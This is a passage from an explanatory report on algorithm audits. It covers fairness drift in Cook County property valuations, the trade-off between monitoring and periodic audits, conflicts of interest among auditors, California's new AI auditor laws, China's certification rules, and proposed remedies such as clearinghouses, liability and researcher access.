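| Northern suburbs, 2022 | About −0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, not statistically significant | Fell from 17.1% to 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | +0.01, not statistically significant | Stayed at about 26.7% |

In Chicago, the reform removed about half of the bias against cheap homes. Liu estimates the improvement for a $200,000 home, compared with a $543,000 home, at about $660 a year in tax, assuming the whole benefit went to the cheaper home. The northern suburbs had less bias to remove. The southern suburbs are more surprising, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, slightly worse than Chicago's.

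Liu attributes the early improvement to rising house prices. Between 2017 and 2022, prices in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods nearly doubled, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The county left its valuations unchanged between reassessments, so rising prices gradually made the overvalued cheap homes less overvalued. The slope improved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county changed any of its 2017 valuations. In 2023, price growth stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest. The new system had been trained on prices from the boom, so it set values too high in those places.

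An auditor would probably have praised the algorithm after examining only Chicago, but might have called it useless after examining only the southern suburbs. Liu calls changes of this kind "fairness drift", a term from a 2025 study by Davis and colleagues. They followed clinical prediction models for eleven years and found that disparities between groups could emerge after deployment. Updating a model sometimes reduced the disparities and sometimes widened them, so regular retraining isn't a reliable fix.

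The Cook County results come from only three areas, so statistical tests are not very informative. The p-value for Chicago was 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08 in another. The county changed its data, model and procedures together, so Liu can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The study also covers only homes that sold. Liu doesn't establish exactly why the new system failed to improve accuracy in the south. The evidence that the disparity changed while the valuations stayed the same is much stronger, because it comes from comparing the same valuations with later prices.

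### Yearly audits or continuous monitoring?

New York requires bias audits on a fixed schedule, and the EU requires a new conformity assessment when the provider substantially modifies the system. Neither rule would have prompted an audit in time to catch the change in Cook County. Liu argues that audits should be timed to market changes, with a fairness check once cheap and expensive homes start to appreciate at different rates.

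The equivalent for a hiring tool would be continuous monitoring, in which software tracks selection rates, the mix of applicants and the version in use. If the employer in the example began its campaign for returning parents a month after its yearly audit, the low impact ratio could go unnoticed until the next audit 11 months later, while monthly monitoring might reveal it within weeks.

Frequent checks are less precise, though, because each one uses less data. With 250 men and 250 women applying each month, the margin of error on the monthly gap would be about eight percentage points, compared with about two and a half for a full year. Testing every month also produces more false alarms, just as testing many groups does. A sensible system would combine several months of data and set stricter thresholds, but this would make it slower to react.

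The company usually does the monitoring itself because it has the data as they arrive. This is cheaper than repeated outside audits, but it lets the company decide which alarms to take seriously. Regular reports to an independent reviewer, as in Meta's housing settlement, are one way to prevent this.

Monitoring is most useful for deciding when to audit. An employer could agree in advance to call in the auditor early if the impact ratio falls below a set level, the mix of applicants changes sharply, or the vendor releases a new version. A yearly audit would still be worthwhile, partly to check that the monitoring works. Monitoring tracks only the measures chosen at the start, and an auditor who looks at the whole system may notice problems those measures miss.

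## Who checks the auditors?

An outside auditor can notice problems that a company's own monitoring misses, but has to be willing to report them. The audit laws in New York City, the EU and Illinois let companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and other companies may then prefer a more lenient firm.

Letting a vendor choose its auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four firms audit hiring tools, and because their methods differ, each has an independent 20% chance of approving a biased tool. If someone else picks the firm, the tool has a 20% chance of approval. If the vendor can try all four in private and show customers only the best report, the chance of getting at least one approval rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

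An auditor may also have sold the company other services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped design. She adds that if the client negotiates a narrow scope for the audit, customers may mistake a limited finding for a broad endorsement.

Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wants AI companies to let external evaluators work inside them. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says the companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the group's more detailed standard does not cover recent employment, past consulting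 or pending job offers. The company also decides whom to invite back, so even an unpaid evaluator who wants future access has a reason to be lenient.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also traces money and staff moving between the AI industry, the charities that fund AI safety work and the evaluators. Such ties are a reason to ask how independent the evaluators are, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

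### What financial auditors have

Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, so financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting and other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

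| | Audits of US public companies' accounts | Algorithm audits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Detailed rules for both the accounts and the audit | A formula in New York; few settled methods elsewhere |
| Licensing | State licences for accountants, and registration for their firms | None in New York; voluntary certification in China; registration in California from 2029 |
| Liability | Investors can sue over some misleading reports, and regulators can fine or bar auditors | Mostly contracts and general law |
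| Inspection of auditors | Every year for the largest firms, and at least every three years for others | No routine inspections in New York or under California's new law |

The EU's notified bodies come closest to the financial audit model. Member states authorise and monitor them, and they normally need liability insurance. But few of the AI Act's high-risk uses require assessment by a notified body, and the technical standards these bodies would apply are unfinished.

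*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in established industries. Copying those features may not be enough to protect the people who rely on algorithm audits. An investor who loses money because audited accounts were false knows about the loss and can often afford a lawyer, while a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone that it was audited.

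### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates an optional designation for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. It probably doesn't cover a fairness audit that a vendor commissions purely for marketing. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

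To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its business details, any certifications, a list of the state laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures. It may remove trade secrets from that description. The state's Government Operations Agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires no exam or minimum qualification to register, although the agency can add professional standards later. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist.

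The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take the job if it has a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one by itself.
- It may not audit anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- People working on the audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
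- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. Leaving out the ban makes it easier for auditing firms to recruit staff, but it doesn't resolve the conflict that Bak-Coleman describes.

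The audit report must include the results, the evidence for them, any important gaps in the information or access the auditor had, and anything within the agreed scope that the auditor did not assess. Many of New York's bias audits would have been more useful if they had met these requirements. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, so investigators could at least examine them later.

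Enforcement depends largely on complaints, and the law does not provide for routine inspections. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. New York City also relied on complaints, and its record suggests that this approach will reveal few bad audits, especially if the public can't read the reports.

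If licensed accountants follow their profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report content, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession that already has a regulator. But an accountancy licence doesn't show that its holder can test a model for bias, so customers will still have to ask who did the technical work.

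The second law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and reach conclusions free from the assessed company's control. The organizations may accept market-rate fees from that company, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, considering factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

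Working groups that advise on the criteria must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know where models tend to fail, but they will be helping to write criteria that their employers may later have to satisfy. A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that could affect its independence.

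No company has to hire one of these organisations, but companies do have some legal reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Whether companies deserve this benefit will depend on standards that don't exist yet.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the registry for a similar reason. According to Citizen Portal, its witness called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. BABL AI, whose chief executive testified for the bill, argued that it would strengthen trust by setting clear criteria for independence and conduct. The firm sells audits, so it benefits from rules that make them look more trustworthy. SB 813 partly addresses the Chamber's objection, since its criteria are due a year before registration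 becomes compulsory, but those criteria won't bind auditors who never seek the designation.

### How China qualifies its auditors

China has done more to check auditors' competence, at least for audits of personal information. Guidelines from the standards committee TC260 divide individual auditors into entry, intermediate and senior levels, according to Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC Reaffirms Identification Rules For Important Data* (2025). The requirements at each level cover law, professional knowledge and skills, project management, and writing and reviewing reports. An industry association evaluates individual auditors.

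Three bodies can certify audit institutions, including the data and technical centre of the CAC, China's internet regulator. In March 2026 they certified a second batch of 14 institutions, according to MLex's *China expands approved auditors for personal data compliance as oversight tightens* (2026). One of the 14 is a research institute under the industry ministry. Such an auditor is not independent of the state, though it may be independent of the company it examines. In February 2026, TC260 began consulting on a national standard for these institutions' capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

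The limit of three consecutive audits for the same company also covers an agency's affiliates and the person in charge, according to Hao, so an agency can't avoid it by moving the work to a sister firm. The agency also may not subcontract the audit. Because the limit is set in audits rather than years, a company with data on more than 10 million people, which needs an audit every two years, could keep the same agency for about six years. A company audited every five years could keep it for about 15. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, limits auditors to ten consecutive years.

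Under the rules for ethics review, a service centre may not re-examine an AI project it has reviewed, since it would be judging its own opinion. But the article that Geopolitechs translates also allows these centres to sell consulting and training, and doesn't expressly stop a centre from advising on a project and then reviewing it. Government departments supervise the centres and could presumably forbid this.

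### ISO/IEC 42006

A company can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, to show that it manages AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates, including that they have auditors who understand AI. It builds on an older standard for management-system certifiers in general, which bars them from selling consultancy on the systems they certify. National accreditation bodies can then check the certifiers.

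This resembles the inspection of financial audit firms more closely than anything in New York's law or AB 1405. But the certificate covers the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures, so a vendor could have an excellent management system and still sell a CV tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. The vendor also chooses and pays the certifier, which leaves accreditation as the only check on the certifier's honesty.

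### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a weak audit lends credibility to a harmful system. There is good evidence that companies and auditors overstate results. Examples include some claims about New York's bias audits and Clearview AI's advertising.

It is less clear how much harm such claims do. To measure this, researchers would have to find out whether favourable audits lead employers to buy worse tools or regulators to investigate less. An employer's lawyers may read an audit far more sceptically than critics of audits expect.

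The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The advocacy group cites New York's law as a mandate that was apparently too narrow to change what employers do.

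California's laws also look vulnerable by this test. SB 813 leaves the choice of risks to standards and methods the agency has not settled yet, and lets companies use an audit in court. If the agency accepts weak standards, companies could gain legal protection without making their systems safer. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose what they left out, which should discourage exaggeration, but only the client is sure to see the disclosure.

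In an even vaguer federal accord, released by the White House on 29 September 2026, large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could commission only a brief review of documents and still say it had kept its promise.

### The case for paid auditors

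Desai nonetheless thinks paid auditors can do credible work. She wants them to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A new service from AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

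Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in this conclusion. But without a paid outsider, there is often no outside check at all. Vendors of hiring tools in the EU will assess themselves, and even an auditor who wants repeat business may be more critical than a vendor's own staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal ones. It also warns that AI evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, which making the assessor independent does not fix.

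Auditors' own complaints include the difficulty of getting data under New York's law. Many assessors are small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

Uninvited researchers have even less protection. Testing a generative AI system usually requires an account, which the company can restrict. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some of the people best placed to contradict a favourable audit may therefore decide not to test the system.

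### What each remedy would fix

If a public body assigned auditors, companies could not pick a friendly one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies.

An experiment on pollution audits suggests that algorithm audits could be more truthful if companies didn't choose or pay their auditors and others might recheck the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from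 a central fund and told them that others might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone achieved. Rechecking an algorithm audit is also harder than rechecking a smokestack if the model has changed since the audit.

The main drawbacks of a clearinghouse are the fees, the staff it would need, and the risk of sending a company an auditor who doesn't understand its product. The proposed fee scheme is also opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. The proposal acknowledges that partisan influence over federal agencies is growing, and a government that controlled auditor assignments could favour some companies or punish others.

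Accreditation addresses incompetence among auditors, which assigning them to companies doesn't. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to oversee an accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose models. Accreditation takes money and paperwork, which large accounting and certification firms can manage more easily than a university laboratory can. If it is introduced too early, it may also lock in poor methods. Accredited auditors also still have a reason to go easy on clients they want to keep.

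Liability for false reports would make it more expensive for auditors to please a client by hiding faults. Suppose an auditor would lose $40,000 a year in fees for five years, or $200,000, by reporting a serious fault. If a false report could cost it $1 million in damages, the expected damages exceed the lost fees only if the chance of having to pay is above 20%. That chance will be low if only the auditor and the client see the report. Liability would also raise insurance costs, drive some small auditors out of the market and encourage others to write reports so cautious that readers learn almost nothing from them.

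Full publication would make the other remedies work better, because outsiders could compare a report with the company's advertising and its earlier audits. It would also cost the state very little. Bogen recommends that auditors disclose their methods and assumptions, which readers need to judge a result. Illinois will require only summaries of its audits of frontier developers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some details are worth withholding, such as unrepaired security flaws or figures for groups so small that readers could identify individuals. Fear of being sued is a weaker reason, but it may lead companies to avoid voluntary audits or ask for vaguer ones. A reasonable compromise would be to publish everything by default and have the auditor, not the company, justify each omission.

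None of these four remedies would do much about an audit that tests for the wrong thing. A competent auditor, assigned by the state and liable for errors, could publish a flawless comparison of men and women without looking at disabled applicants. Access for independent researchers is the best remedy, because they can investigate harms that neither lawmakers nor the client thought to include.

Wider access brings risks to privacy and security, and companies would have to distinguish researchers from attackers. Researchers also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports this as one of the main demands from a workshop on outside evaluation. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that a number of respondents to its consultation wanted a safe harbour for researchers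 and perhaps for some auditors. A law could protect people who test a system in good faith and still make auditors liable for knowingly or recklessly publishing false results.
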